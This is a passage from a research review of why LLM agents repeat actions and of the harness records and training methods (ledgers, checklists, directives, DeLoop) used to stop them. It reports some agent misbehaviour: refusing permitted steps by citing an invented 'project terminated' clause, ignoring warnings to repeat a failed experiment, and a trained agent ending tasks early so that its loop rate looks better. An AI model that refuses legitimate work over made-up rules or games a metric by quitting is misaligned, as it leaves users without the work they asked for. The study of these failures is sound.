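The false messages also changed how often the agents repeated the action. In 40 of the tasks, the original action had added a row to the database. When the history wrongly showed that this had failed, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of its runs, compared with 4% when the history correctly showed success. A false record of failure can therefore lead an agent to repeat an action that does harm when repeated, such as making a payment.

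A false success message was less persuasive. When the change had been undone but the message reported success, the two models still repeated the request in 53% of runs, which suggests that they often discovered the problem. The wording of the messages may explain some of the difference, since only the failure message stated outright what had happened to the data.

### What to keep when changing a history

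These results suggest that when a harness shortens or edits an agent's history, it should keep what the agent learned from its failures and ensure that everything in the history is currently true.

Deleting a failed step breaks the first part of the rule, because the agent may try the same thing again. Rewriting a failure as a success breaks the second part, because the agent has no reason to fix what it believes is finished. A summary can do either, by leaving out a failed attempt or listing an unfinished step as done. Jain and Vedam's fresh context accurately described the state of the files, but it contained almost nothing learned in the earlier attempt.

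The rule allows the harness to replace the exact text of a failed call with a short description, which worked about as well for Qwen3-8B. For very small models, the exact text may itself encourage repeats. The harness can also remove the failed steps and still have a true history if it restores the files and databases to their earlier state and adds a line about what failed and why. Pakhomov and colleagues changed only one entry at a time, so a harness that follows the rule throughout a long run still needs testing.

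Timeouts are the hardest case because the harness may be unable to determine whether the action succeeded. An accurate history then records the outcome as unknown, so the agent has a reason to check it before trying again.

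## Do written records of past attempts stop repetition?

A harness can give the agent a separate record of its attempts, so that the agent doesn't have to search a long history for them and doesn't lose them when that history is compacted. Such records often reduce repetition, but agents still redo steps that a record in their context marks as done. If the record is accurate, it works better when the harness turns it into instructions or refuses actions that contradict it.

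### Who writes the record

In Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), an agent that fails writes a short account of what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt. *DAEDALUS* (2026) uses a list of lessons, which a model revises after every attempt, keeping those that still seem right and dropping any that the latest attempt proved wrong. The model is told whether the attempt succeeded, but nothing checks its explanation of why.

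Other records leave less to the model's interpretation.

| Kind of record | Who writes it | When it changes | What makes an entry true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | The model | After an attempt, or when the agent gets stuck | The model's judgement |
| Retrieved memory | The harness, which stores past steps or has a model extract facts from them | After each exchange | A stored step is an exact copy, but an extracted fact can be wrong |
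| Ledger of tried actions | Usually the agent | As the agent works | The agent's own report |
| Checklist of planned steps | The agent or the harness | When a step's status changes | The agent's report, or proof that the step ran |
| Task state kept by the harness | Software outside the model | When the harness accepts new evidence | Proof that the step ran |

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) compares two kinds of notes given to agents when they retry a failed bug fix in a Python program. The first is a lesson that the model wrote about the failed attempt, including its guess at the root cause. The second is a digest that a program compiled from the test output, listing the failing tests, the error lines and the files the agent changed. The digest can't be wrong about which tests failed, but it doesn't explain why they failed.

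A different model can also write the record. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), a separate "curator" agent describes each failure from the files the attempt left behind. It doesn't see the failed agent's account, in which the agent may present a bad idea as a near miss.

*SearchOS-V1* (2026) has several search agents share one record of failures, so that one agent doesn't repeat what another has tried. Each entry holds the type of failure, advice, when it last happened, and a count of how many times it has happened. The advice against retrying gets stronger as the count rises. Because the count is stored outside the history, it isn't lost when the history is compacted.

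### Records kept in summaries

Chen and colleagues tested several kinds of record with Qwen3-8B on their 300 CodeGym tasks. The harness compacted the history at 4,096 tokens, except in the full-history runs.

| What the agent had | Loop rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Retrieval memory | 42.7% | 27.7% |
| Summary with a trace of executed calls | 52.0% | 25.0% |
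| Standard summary, plus reflection when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% |
| Standard summary | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Summary with a ledger of tried actions | 62.7% | 23.3% |

Only retrieval memory clearly lowered the loop rate. Most of these figures come from a single run of the 300 tasks, where chance can move a loop rate by five or six percentage points either way, so the trace and the ledger may have made no difference.

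This is surprising, because the same model was much less likely to repeat a call when a single sentence in its summary recorded it. Some calls may have been missing from the ledgers, or the small chance of ignoring an entry may have added up over a long run. We can't tell which explanation is right from the loop rates alone.

With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a structured trace of the model's actions did worst. Among runs long enough for the harness to compact them, the model looped in 64.4% with the trace and 47.1% with standard summaries. It also solved fewer tasks with the trace (46.3% against 54.7%). This might be because a trace gives the model more old calls to copy, but that is a guess.

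The loop rate is a poor measure of reflection in this test, because the harness asked the model to criticise its own behaviour only after a detector had found it stuck. By then, the run would usually have counted as looping already. Run length is more informative, and it barely changed, from 15.0 steps to 14.6. A plain reminder at the same moment did no better. Neither result is strong evidence about how well Reflexion works in its original form, where the agent reflects between attempts.

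### An accurate record and four ways to use it

When a ledger fails to stop repetition, either the ledger is wrong or the agent ignores it. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities by giving agents an accurate ledger and varying how strongly it affected their actions. They used full runs of the purchasing projects from the trap-turn test, in which the user also asks for steps out of order and changes the plan.

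The record is a state machine, which defines the status of each step and the events that can change it:

G = (V, E, σ, α)

V is the set of steps, E lists which steps require which others, σ gives each step's status, and α contains the finished steps that the user has explicitly told the agent to redo. A step is cancelled if the user has cancelled it and done if there is proof that the agent carried it out. It is blocked if any of its prerequisites is unfinished. Otherwise, the agent can do it.

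The agent carries out a step by writing a receipt, a line such as "ref RC-4808/#W1941" that gives the step's code and the work-order number of the current request. Only a receipt counts as proof that the step was done. If the agent just writes that a step is finished, or repeats an old receipt, the state doesn't change.

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of connecting this state to the agent:

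- The agent has only the transcript of the conversation, including the project plan.
- The harness also adds an exact checklist of every step's status to each message from the user.
- Instead of the checklist, the harness works out which step the user means and adds a single directive, such as an order not to redo a finished step.
- The harness gives the directive and also refuses to book any work that the state forbids.

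Each episode has 44 turns. The user twice asks for blocked steps, twice mentions finished steps, once asks about a cancelled step, and once gives a genuine order to redo something. The agent succeeds only if it carries out every step it should and none that it shouldn't. The table shows the share of successful episodes for ten-step projects, with 128 episodes in each cell.

| What the agent had | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning at each turn | Qwen3.6-35B |
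|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Exact checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directives | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Directives and refusals | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The checklist was always correct, while the directives relied on a version of the plan that the agent's own model had extracted, with occasional errors. The directives still did better, so more accurate information can't explain the difference.

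The 98% for refusals measures the harness more than the agent. A simple script that tries to book every request, with no memory of what it has done, scores 99% with the same gate, and 100% if the gate uses the correct plan instead of the extracted one.

One of the ten-step episodes shows the differences. At turn 15, Qwen3-235B obtained an insurance certificate for a delivery and booked it under work order W1941. At turn 20, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new number, W7375, but didn't order a redo. With only the transcript, the agent booked the certificate again. With the checklist, it wrote that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" but booked it again anyway. With the directive, it replied that it had completed the step under W1941 and nothing more was needed. In the version with refusals, the agent repeated the old receipt, so the harness had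 nothing to refuse. At turn 37, the user reported a problem with the certificate and ordered a redo, which made repeating the step legitimate.

### Why did the agent's own ledger beat the checklist?

Zhang and colleagues also had Qwen3-235B keep its own ledger by writing a line whenever a step's status changed. Nobody verified these lines, but the agent succeeded in 70% of episodes with its ledger and 55% with the exact checklist. They attribute this to writing down a status, which they say commits the agent to it more than reading one does.

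The detailed results suggest a less interesting reason. The table covers the same ten-step projects without reasoning and includes two kinds of retrieved memory. All the records supplement the full transcript. Mem0 is a memory system that uses a model to extract facts from past exchanges.

| Record added to the transcript | Finished steps redone in 128 episodes | Success | Success under the lenient scoring |
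|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 38% | 50% |
| Facts extracted by Mem0 | 67 | 43% | 48% |
| Exact copies of similar exchanges | 34 | 67% | 73% |
| The agent's own ledger | 27 | 70% | 81% |
| Exact checklist | 25 | 55% | 79% |

The ledger and the checklist reduced repeats by about the same amount. Many of the checklist's extra failures came from replies about cancelled steps, in which the agent declined the request but quoted the step's code and the new work-order number. The main scoring counts these replies as carrying out the step, but the lenient scoring doesn't. Under the lenient scoring, the number of cancelled steps counted as carried out with the checklist falls from 36 to 1, and the two records perform almost equally well.

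So the ledger probably changed how the agent worded its refusals more than what it decided to do. The wording can still matter, because software that scans the agent's reply for booking lines would book the cancelled step.

An agent may also write an entry and then fail to act on it. In 24 of the 26 repeats with the ledger, the agent had already marked the step as done in its own list.

Retrieving exact copies halved the number of repeats, and on the 33 turns where the agent still repeated a step, the copies never included that step's receipt. With Mem0, the retrieved facts named the finished step and its receipt number on 28 of the 66 turns where the agent repeated a step. A paraphrase of the receipt seems to have influenced the agent less than the receipt itself, which fits the trap-turn results, where this model relied on its own original booking line. Neither memory could replace the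 transcript. When the agent had only the plan, the last two exchanges and the retrieved memories, it failed every ten-step episode, mostly by leaving out required steps.

When the agents used real tool calls instead of booking lines, the checklist helped the larger model much more. Over 50 episodes, Qwen3-235B redid 39 finished steps with the transcript and 2 with the checklist. Qwen3.6-35B redid only 7 with the transcript, and the checklist didn't reduce that number.

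### Directives depend on obedience

A directive saves the agent from working out what the record implies, but the agent still has to follow it. In 15-step projects, Qwen3-235B obeyed 275 of 276 directives not to redo a finished step, and DeepSeek V4 Pro obeyed all 64 it received. Qwen3.6-35B obeyed 196 of 270, though many of its violations may have been booking lines it wrote while explaining that the work was done.

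The directive's position also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues moved it from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, Qwen3-235B's success fell from 84% to 39%, no better than with the transcript alone.

### What reasoning at each turn changed

When Qwen3-235B reasoned before each reply, having the transcript raised its success rate from 38% to 80% and cut the number of finished steps it redid from 70 to 17. The exact checklist added nothing in the ten-step projects, but in 15-step projects with many prerequisites it raised success from 63% with the transcript to 88%. Refusals no longer had a measurable advantage over directives in either kind of project.

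Reasoning helped this much only because the project plan said that the agent should do each step once. In episodes without that sentence, Qwen3-235B succeeded 29% of the time with reasoning and 27% without it. When Zhang and colleagues added the sentence, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning went from succeeding in 16 of 32 episodes to succeeding in all 32. If nobody has said that a step should be done only once, an agent can reasonably treat a second request as a new order. Reasoning helps the agent apply a rule it knows, but the agent can't learn that rule from a record of completed steps.

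Reasoning also caused some new mistakes. Across all project sizes, Qwen3-235B declined a permitted step 12 times while reasoning, and in nine of those cases it cited a "project terminated" clause that did not exist.

### What if the record is wrong?

The more strongly a record controls the agent, the more its errors matter. Zhang and colleagues tested this by corrupting the state behind the refusals. Success fell from 98% to 72% with about 0.8 errors per episode, and to 41% with about two. The worst kind of error was falsely marking a step as done. In the 12 episodes where that was the only corruption, the agent failed every time, usually because it obeyed a directive to skip work that was still needed.

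Even when the state is correct, the harness can match a request to the wrong step. When another model reworded the user's messages, the harness still identified the right step about 98% of the time. Most of its errors came from the phrase "the major equipment acquisition", which it matched to a neighbouring step instead of the main equipment order. A single error is enough to fail an episode, so success fell from 92% to 58% with directives and from 100% to 78% with refusals. Rewording had no clear effect on success with the transcript or the checklist, and the checklist's 61% was now close to the directives' 58%.

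### Two outside benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues then applied the same ideas to the airline tasks of τ²-bench, in which an agent handles bookings for simulated customers. A model turned the airline's policy into 16 rules, such as the conditions for cancelling a ticket. Refusing actions that broke these rules raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. Showing the agent which rules applied raised success to 52%, and warning it once before letting it proceed raised success to 49%. The differences are too small to rank the three methods. Refusals made no measurable difference for Qwen3.6-35B because it broke a rule in only 3.5% of episodes without them, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B.

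Refusals hurt performance on PM-Bench, which simulates a week in which the agent must notice when each of 81 tasks falls due. Often the only cue is a remark in a short description of the day, and deciding whether it applies takes judgment. The score combines the share of due tasks that the agent chose with the share of its choices that were due. A perfect score is 1.

| What the agent had | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
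|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own ledger | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Checklist of tasks and their cues | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directives | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Refusal of tasks judged not due | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Refusal of finished or cancelled tasks only | 0.72 | 0.66 |

For Qwen3.6-35B, the harness blocked about 21 choices per run as not due, but about 17 of them were due. The checklist did best or tied for best with both models, since it reminded the agent what each task was waiting for and left the judgement to the agent.

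Neither benchmark tests repetition directly. The airline rules mostly cover what a customer is entitled to, and PM-Bench removes a task from the menu once the agent has done it. Both benchmarks still suggest that a harness should enforce only facts it can verify. A receipt can prove that a step is finished, but deciding whether a failed action would fail again often takes judgement, as the decisions in PM-Bench do.

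### Do records of failures prevent the same failure?

Written warnings about failures don't reliably stop agents either. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a research agent that trained machine-learning models. The agent was instructed not to test training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) again because it caused overfitting. It did so at least six times across several runs, each time reasoning that the context was now different. That can be a good reason to retry, since another model might not overfit after 100 epochs, but here the result was the same each time. The case doesn't show how often the agent would have repeated the test without the warning.

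A record of a failed attempt may also be of little use to an agent that doesn't understand why the attempt failed. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on visual puzzles in which a legal move can make the level unsolvable without any warning. When told that a puzzle was lost, the agents restarted it, but most reached a dead end again, with or without a memory of the failed attempt. They chose moves that made visible progress and overlooked the options those moves used up. A human player also reached dead ends in 52 of 69 attempts at one of the games, but still solved every level.

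A record may be more useful if it shows what the agent has already tried from its present position. *Beyond Semantic Organization* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a memory called MAGE that stores actions and their results as a tree. When a check finds a mistake, MAGE returns the agent's history to an earlier point and starts a new branch there. The agent no longer sees the full failed branch, but it gets a hint about what it tried and a note on what went wrong. Ordinary retrieval looks for similar text, so it can mix failed attempts with successful ones.

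On MemoryArena, a benchmark of long tasks with interdependent steps, MAGE raised average success by 7.8 to 20.4 percentage points over the alternatives. It also used 55.1% fewer tokens than keeping the full history. These gains can't be credited to fewer repeats alone, because MAGE also changes how the harness summarises the history, checks each summary and lets the agent go back. Researchers could isolate the effect of the hints by returning agents to the same point with and without them and counting how often each group retries the failed action.

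## Can an agent learn from its own runs not to repeat itself?

An agent can read a record of its past attempts and still repeat a step, but training can change how it responds to that record. DeLoop, the most direct effort so far, trains a model on the loops in its own runs. This training removed most exact repeats in CodeGym, but the agent also ended tasks much sooner and skipped more of the worthwhile retries.

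### Why copying successful runs is not enough

Developers often train an agent to imitate successful runs, usually those of a stronger model. *Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that if these runs contain only correct steps, the model never sees how to recover from a mistake. When it later makes a mistake, its history no longer resembles the training examples, and one error can lead to more.

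Chen and colleagues tried to reduce loops through imitation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 examples from CodeGym runs that had solved the task. In tests with compaction, the model's loop rate fell from 57.3% to 42.7% after fine-tuning, but the share of tasks it solved also fell, from 25.1% to 21.3%.

Examples of corrections don't reliably teach recovery either. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer maths problems twice. Before the second answer, they told the model that its first might contain an error, but not whether it did.

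| Training | First answer right | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Imitating the model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| The same, plus pairs of two right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| SCoRe (reinforcement learning) | 60.0% | 64.4% |

The model that imitated only successful corrections turned a right answer into a wrong one on 19.6% of the problems. The model in the fourth row never corrected a wrong answer. Kumar and colleagues also found that a model trained on paired answers got better at correcting the original model's mistakes but worse at correcting its own. Training had changed the mistakes it made, so the old corrections no longer fitted them.

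Their own method, SCoRe, therefore trains on mistakes the model makes during training. It still has to rule out an easy solution, in which the model gives the best first answer it can and then leaves it alone. SCoRe does this in two stages. It first trains the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. It then rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

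bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. The model earns an extra α for correcting a mistake and loses α for changing a right answer to a wrong one. SCoRe needs a program that checks answers against known solutions during training, but not afterwards. Kumar and colleagues tested it only on maths and code with two attempts, so their results are weak evidence of how it would work for an agent that takes dozens of steps.

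### Earlier methods that train agents on failed runs

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ETO, a method that trains an agent by comparing its failures with an expert's successes. The agent first imitates expert runs. It then attempts the same tasks, and whenever it scores lower than the expert, training makes the expert's run more probable relative to the agent's. ETO needs expert runs and a final score for each attempt. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised the average score on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks from 53.0 to 65.0 out of 100.

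Song and colleagues also tried comparing single actions. On the shopping tasks of WebShop, this cut the average score from 63.1 to 8.3, and gentler training settings only brought it back to 62.8. They suspect that a run's final score poorly reflects the quality of any one step. ETO also needed to start from a model trained by imitation. When they applied it to the untrained model, the WebShop score fell from 17.9 to 12.5.

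Agent-R teaches recovery more directly by joining a failed run to a successful one. A search program attempts a task many times, and some attempts share their opening steps before diverging. The environment's final score separates good branches from bad ones. The model then reads its own failed branch and labels each action good, bad or uncertain, according to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026). Agent-R cuts the branch after the first bad action, inserts a short remark, such as a resolution to try something else, and continues with the good branch. The final score is the only outside signal, although Yuan and colleagues also wrote the ten possible remarks by hand.

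The joined runs may be inconsistent, because the good branch split off before the bad actions and its observations come from an environment where those actions never happened. If a bad action changed something, the observations that follow it in the training example won't show the change. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by restoring the environment to its state at the point of the mistake and letting the model continue from there.

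Yuan and colleagues report that Agent-R beat other training methods by 5.59% and helped agents avoid loops. But when Dong and colleagues reproduced the method with Qwen3-8B, the model averaged 40.1 on five tool-use benchmarks, compared with 40.2 without the training. Yuan and colleagues had not used those benchmarks, so this doesn't contradict their results, but it suggests that the skill may not carry over to new tools.

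### How DeLoop turns a loop into a training example

DeLoop needs no expert, final score or answer checker. Chen and colleagues let the agent attempt training tasks and apply their exact-repeat rule to every step. Suppose the rule flags the action aₜ. The miner, a program that extracts training pairs from the runs, takes

x = the history before step t

y⁻ = aₜ, the rejected action

y⁺ = the first later action that is neither a looping action nor the same call as aₜ

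If the run ends before such an action occurs, the miner skips the loop.

In the run where the agent was counting clusters of servers, the rejected action is the repeated search from row 3, column 0. The chosen action is `MarkVisited(row=3, col=0)`, which the agent took later. The agent could already have marked the server when it repeated the search, so the pair gives it a better action for the same history.

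Moving a later action back to an earlier point could cause trouble if the agent had learned something in between. The rule limits this risk because every step between the two actions is either a loop or a new result from the same call, which gives the agent little chance to learn anything else.

However, the miner doesn't check whether the chosen action was any good. In another pair, the rejected action is a repeated search for land and the chosen action is `Done(answer=1)`, which ends the task with an answer the miner never checked. Of the 8,000 pairs used for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from runs that failed.

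### The preference loss

DeLoop uses direct preference optimization (DPO), the same training method as ETO. For each pair, training reduces the loss

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training writes y after the history x, and θ stands for the weights that training adjusts. π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, here 0.05, sets how far the model must move from the original before the loss levels off.

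At the start, the two models are identical. Both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. During Chen and colleagues' training run, the average log-probability of the chosen actions went from −44.0 to −51.1, and that of the looping actions from −40.6 to −132.6. The expression inside σ is then

0.05 × (−7.1) − 0.05 × (−92.0) = 4.25

and a pair with this value has a loss of about 0.014.

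So training reduced the loss even though it made the chosen actions less likely, because it lowered the probability of the looping actions far more. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, and it doesn't control which other actions gain the lost probability.

Chen and colleagues also tried adding a term that directly rewards the chosen action. This raised the log-probability of the chosen action to −3.1, but it also raised that of the looping action to −28.7, and the loop rate was 27.0%, compared with 6.1% without the term. Imitating only the chosen actions left the loop rate at 37.7%. Learning what to do instead evidently doesn't stop the agent from repeating itself unless training also makes the repeated action less likely.

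### What the training achieved

Chen and colleagues trained five models on loops from the models' own runs and tested them on CodeGym tasks not used in training, with compaction at 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
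| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

Every model looped much less. The two that lost about two thirds of their steps barely improved at the tasks, while the three that kept more of their steps solved about six or seven percentage points more of them. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, this reversed most of the drop in success that compaction had caused.

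DeLoop also reduced loops more than methods that use task outcomes. All of these were tested on Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Outside signal | Loop rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Imitating runs with the full history | None | 43.7% | 26.3% |
| Imitating solved runs | Task success | 42.7% | 21.3% |
| Imitating only DeLoop's chosen actions | None | 37.7% | 21.3% |
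| Preference pairs ranked by outcome | Task success | 34.7% | 25.7% |
| Loop pairs selected with the help of outcomes | Task success | 22.3% | 25.7% |
| DeLoop | None | 6.1% | 25.9% |

An adaptation of Agent-R's splicing yielded only 1,000 examples. It brought the loop rate to 52.3%, compared with 45.1% for DeLoop with the same number of pairs.

The choice of pairs matters. When Chen and colleagues trained the agent on random pairs of actions from its own runs, the loop rate on a separate set of 128 tasks was 69.5%, slightly above the untrained model's 66.1%. Training on about the same number of loop pairs cut the rate to 9.4%.

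They also kept the rejected actions and replaced the chosen ones. The loop rate was 41.9% when the replacement was a random earlier action from the same history and 36.1% when it was the chosen action from another pair, compared with 5.7% in the matching DeLoop runs. Both replacements are easy to improve on, because an earlier action from the same history is itself a repeat, and an action from another puzzle may call a tool that the current puzzle doesn't have.

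### Did fewer loops lead to more solved tasks?

The gains at 14 and 32 billion parameters suggest that they did, but two other results suggest otherwise. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the 8,000 pairs from the smaller Qwen3-8B, its loop rate fell to 9.3%, lower than with its own pairs. But it solved 44.3% of tasks, about the same as before training and eight points less than with its own pairs. The smaller model's alternatives may have been worse, or the larger number of pairs may have changed the model too much.

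Training Qwen3-8B only on pairs mined outside CodeGym, in ALFWorld's household games and similar environments, raised its CodeGym success rate by six points to 31.3%. It still looped in 55.3% of its CodeGym runs, almost as often as before, and took as many steps. The success rate was the highest of any mix of pairs tested, but it comes from a single run, and chance could account for much of the gain. Learning better actions seems to matter at least as much for success as avoiding repeats.

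### Did the agent learn to recover or to stop?

The steps per task raise the concern that an agent may avoid loops by ending the task before it can repeat anything. Chen and colleagues checked what Qwen3-8B did next at 250 points where an untrained agent had looped, on tasks that were not in the training data.

| Next action | Untrained | DeLoop |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the looping call | 15.6% | 6.0% |
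| Takes the action that broke the loop in the original run | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Ends the task | 3.6% | 24.0% |
| Makes some other call | 45.2% | 33.2% |
| Writes something the harness can't parse | 14.8% | 17.6% |

The agent repeated itself less often, but it was no more likely to take the action that had broken the loop. Instead, it ended the task nearly seven times as often. Ended tasks rose by about twice as much as repeats fell, so the agent also ended tasks at points where it would otherwise have tried something else.

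This resembles the easy solution that SCoRe was designed to rule out. DeLoop's loss penalizes repeating but not stopping too early, and some of the chosen actions even train the agent to stop.

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason for reporting steps alongside loop rates. Suppose an agent can't tell repeats from new actions, and each action it takes after compaction has at least a probability δ of being a loop. If it makes at most ε looping actions per task on average, then

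W ≤ ε/δ

where W is the average number of actions it takes after compaction, not counting final answers and calls that only look at the puzzle. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, it can take only half an action per task. A low loop rate together with very short runs is therefore what we would expect from an agent that has not learned to track its attempts at all.

A steady success rate of about 25% doesn't show that the agent is still working through the tasks. With a learning rate almost four times as high, DeLoop produced an agent that took 1.6 steps per task and looped in 0.7% of runs. It still solved 19.3% of the tasks, about three quarters as many as the untrained agent solved in 15 steps. An agent can hardly work through a multi-step puzzle in one or two calls, so many CodeGym answers must be easy to guess or infer from the task description.

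Ending sooner could account for part of the larger models' gains. The harness stops every run after 30 turns, and an agent still looping at that point has given no answer, whereas one that stops earlier and guesses will sometimes be right.

### Chen and colleagues' reply

Chen and colleagues argue that shorter runs don't fully explain the drop in loops. They measured the share of steps that were looping actions at each stage of a run.

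| Steps | Untrained | DeLoop |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| 6–10 | 22.3% | 4.1% |
| 11–15 | 32.8% | 7.0% |
| 16–20 | 42.8% | 25.7% |

In comparisons of runs of similar length, the loop rate fell from 33.2% to 13.1% for runs of 6 to 10 steps and from 69.1% to 29.2% for runs of 11 to 20 steps.

Shorter runs could explain most of the fall from 57.3% to 6.1%, but not all of it. If every untrained run had ended after five steps, at most 5 × 4.1%, or about 20%, would have contained a loop.

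The agent may be stopping where it would have looped. Many of the runs heading for a loop would then end before step 11, leaving those in which the agent found something else to do. The share of looping steps would fall in these remaining runs even if the agent had learned only when to quit. Comparing runs of equal length has the same weakness.

Chen and colleagues' last and most useful piece of evidence comes from the 164 of the 300 tasks that the trained agent answered within four steps on average. Both agents solved 30.1% of their runs on these tasks, the trained agent in 2.7 steps and the untrained agent in 13.0. The untrained agent's ten extra steps were mostly wasted, so the trained agent saved steps by quitting early. But the comparison is uncertain enough that the trained agent's true success rate could be about six percentage points lower than the untrained agent's. Both agents also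 got about 70% of these runs wrong, and an agent that had learned to use its history well should have been able to turn some of the ten extra steps into right answers.

In a fairer test of recovery, the harness would prompt the untrained agent for a final answer as soon as the agent loops. If that agent matched DeLoop's success rate, the training would have taught little beyond when to stop.

### Does the training carry over to other tasks?

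A version called DeLoop-Mix adds 4,635 pairs from three other sources, including ALFWorld and command-line tasks. In CodeGym, it looped in 10.1% of runs and solved 30.3% of tasks. With the ledger of tried actions, which had not helped the untrained model, it looped in 11.3% of runs and solved 29.0% of tasks. The untrained model with the same ledger looped in 62.7% of runs and solved 23.3% of tasks.

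Chen and colleagues then tested it in four other environments, each with its own repeat detector. Open-AgentRL is a different harness that runs the ALFWorld games.

| Environment | Loop rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 55.2% → 27.6% | 37.3% → 38.1% |
| Open-AgentRL | 79.0% → 73.5% | 43.9% → 45.5% |
| AppWorld | 73.7% → 40.9% | 7.0% → 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld | 96.5% → 83.5% | 3.5% → 1.5% |

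The training pairs included other games from ALFWorld in both harnesses, so AppWorld and ScienceWorld are the real tests of transfer. In both, the agent looped less often but also succeeded slightly less often. The untrained model solved so few of these tasks that the declines could be due to chance. They could also mean that the trained agent gives up sooner on long tasks whose solutions it can't guess.

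The results in web research are better. On the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, DeLoop-Mix lowered the loop rate from 22.4% to 1.2% without losing accuracy, and training on CodeGym pairs alone lowered it to 6.4%. The most encouraging result came from Qwen3-32B after training only on CodeGym pairs. It looped in 54.5% of ALFWorld games, down from 64.9%, and won 42.5%, up from 33.6%.

### What happened to useful repeats

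The training reduced useless repeats more than useful ones. In Qwen3-8B's CodeGym runs, looping actions fell from 24.9% to 2.5% of steps. Repeated calls that returned something new fell from 10.6% to 5.8%, so their share of all repeats rose from 29.9% to 69.8%.

These percentages understate the drop in the number of useful repeats, because runs also became much shorter. The untrained agent made about 1.6 per task, and the trained agent about 0.3. Some of these repeats were probably unnecessary, since the agent doesn't always need the new result.

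Chen and colleagues also ran their test on the trained agent, comparing points where repeating a call would be a loop with points where a retry is reasonable. The table shows how often each agent repeated the call.

| History shown to the agent | Loop points: untrained | Loop points: DeLoop | Retry points: untrained | Retry points: DeLoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call was ever made | 73.7% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 63.3% |
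| The same, with a note that the call was proposed but not run | 73.9% | 41.0% | 66.7% | 31.9% |
| Full history, with the call and its result | 16.5% | 8.3% | 51.7% | 36.1% |

With the full history, the trained agent made the pointless call half as often, but it also skipped the reasonable retry in nearly two thirds of cases. It was about four times as likely to repeat a call when a retry was reasonable as when it was pointless, up from three times before training. Its judgement improved somewhat, but it also became generally reluctant to repeat calls.

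The row with the note is more worrying. The agent had not made the call yet, so the note gave it no reason to avoid the call, and the untrained agent ignored it. After training, the note alone cut the rate from 61.4% to 41.0% at loop points and from 63.3% to 31.9% at retry points. The model seems to have learned partly to avoid calls that its context mentions, whether or not it has made them. An agent like this might write a plan and then be less likely to carry it out.

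Near repeats are harder to judge because DeLoop's detector doesn't count them. In CodeGym, the agent didn't learn to evade the rule by changing an argument slightly, and near-duplicate calls fell from 34.3% to 19.0% of actions. But such calls were more common in solved tasks than in failed ones, so the drop may partly reflect less exploration. When the miner also treated nearly identical results as the same, the loop rate fell to 3.0%, but the agent solved only 20.0% of tasks.

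### Training an agent to track its attempts

DeLoop teaches the agent that certain repeats are bad. To track its attempts, an agent also needs examples in which repeating the identical call is right because the world has changed, but the miner never searches for these. A repeated call can be the chosen action if it happens to return something new, but under the rule, it must differ from the call it replaces.

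Building pairs of examples around the same call could fill the gap. In the server puzzle, let a be the search from row 3, column 0, and b the call that marks the server there as visited.

| History | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has searched and found 3,0 but not marked it | b | a |
| The agent has searched, found 3,0 and marked it | a | b |

A model that has only learned to avoid repeats gets the second example wrong, and one that always searches again gets the first wrong. To get both right, a model must base its choice on whether the server has been marked. The same design works for failed calls, with one history in which the agent has fixed the cause of an error and another in which it hasn't.

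A sensible retry after a temporary fault can still fail, so the label has to come from the actual state of the environment and should not depend on the retry's outcome. A simulator that records whether a service is down for good could provide it. Unlike DeLoop, this kind of training would therefore need an outside signal.

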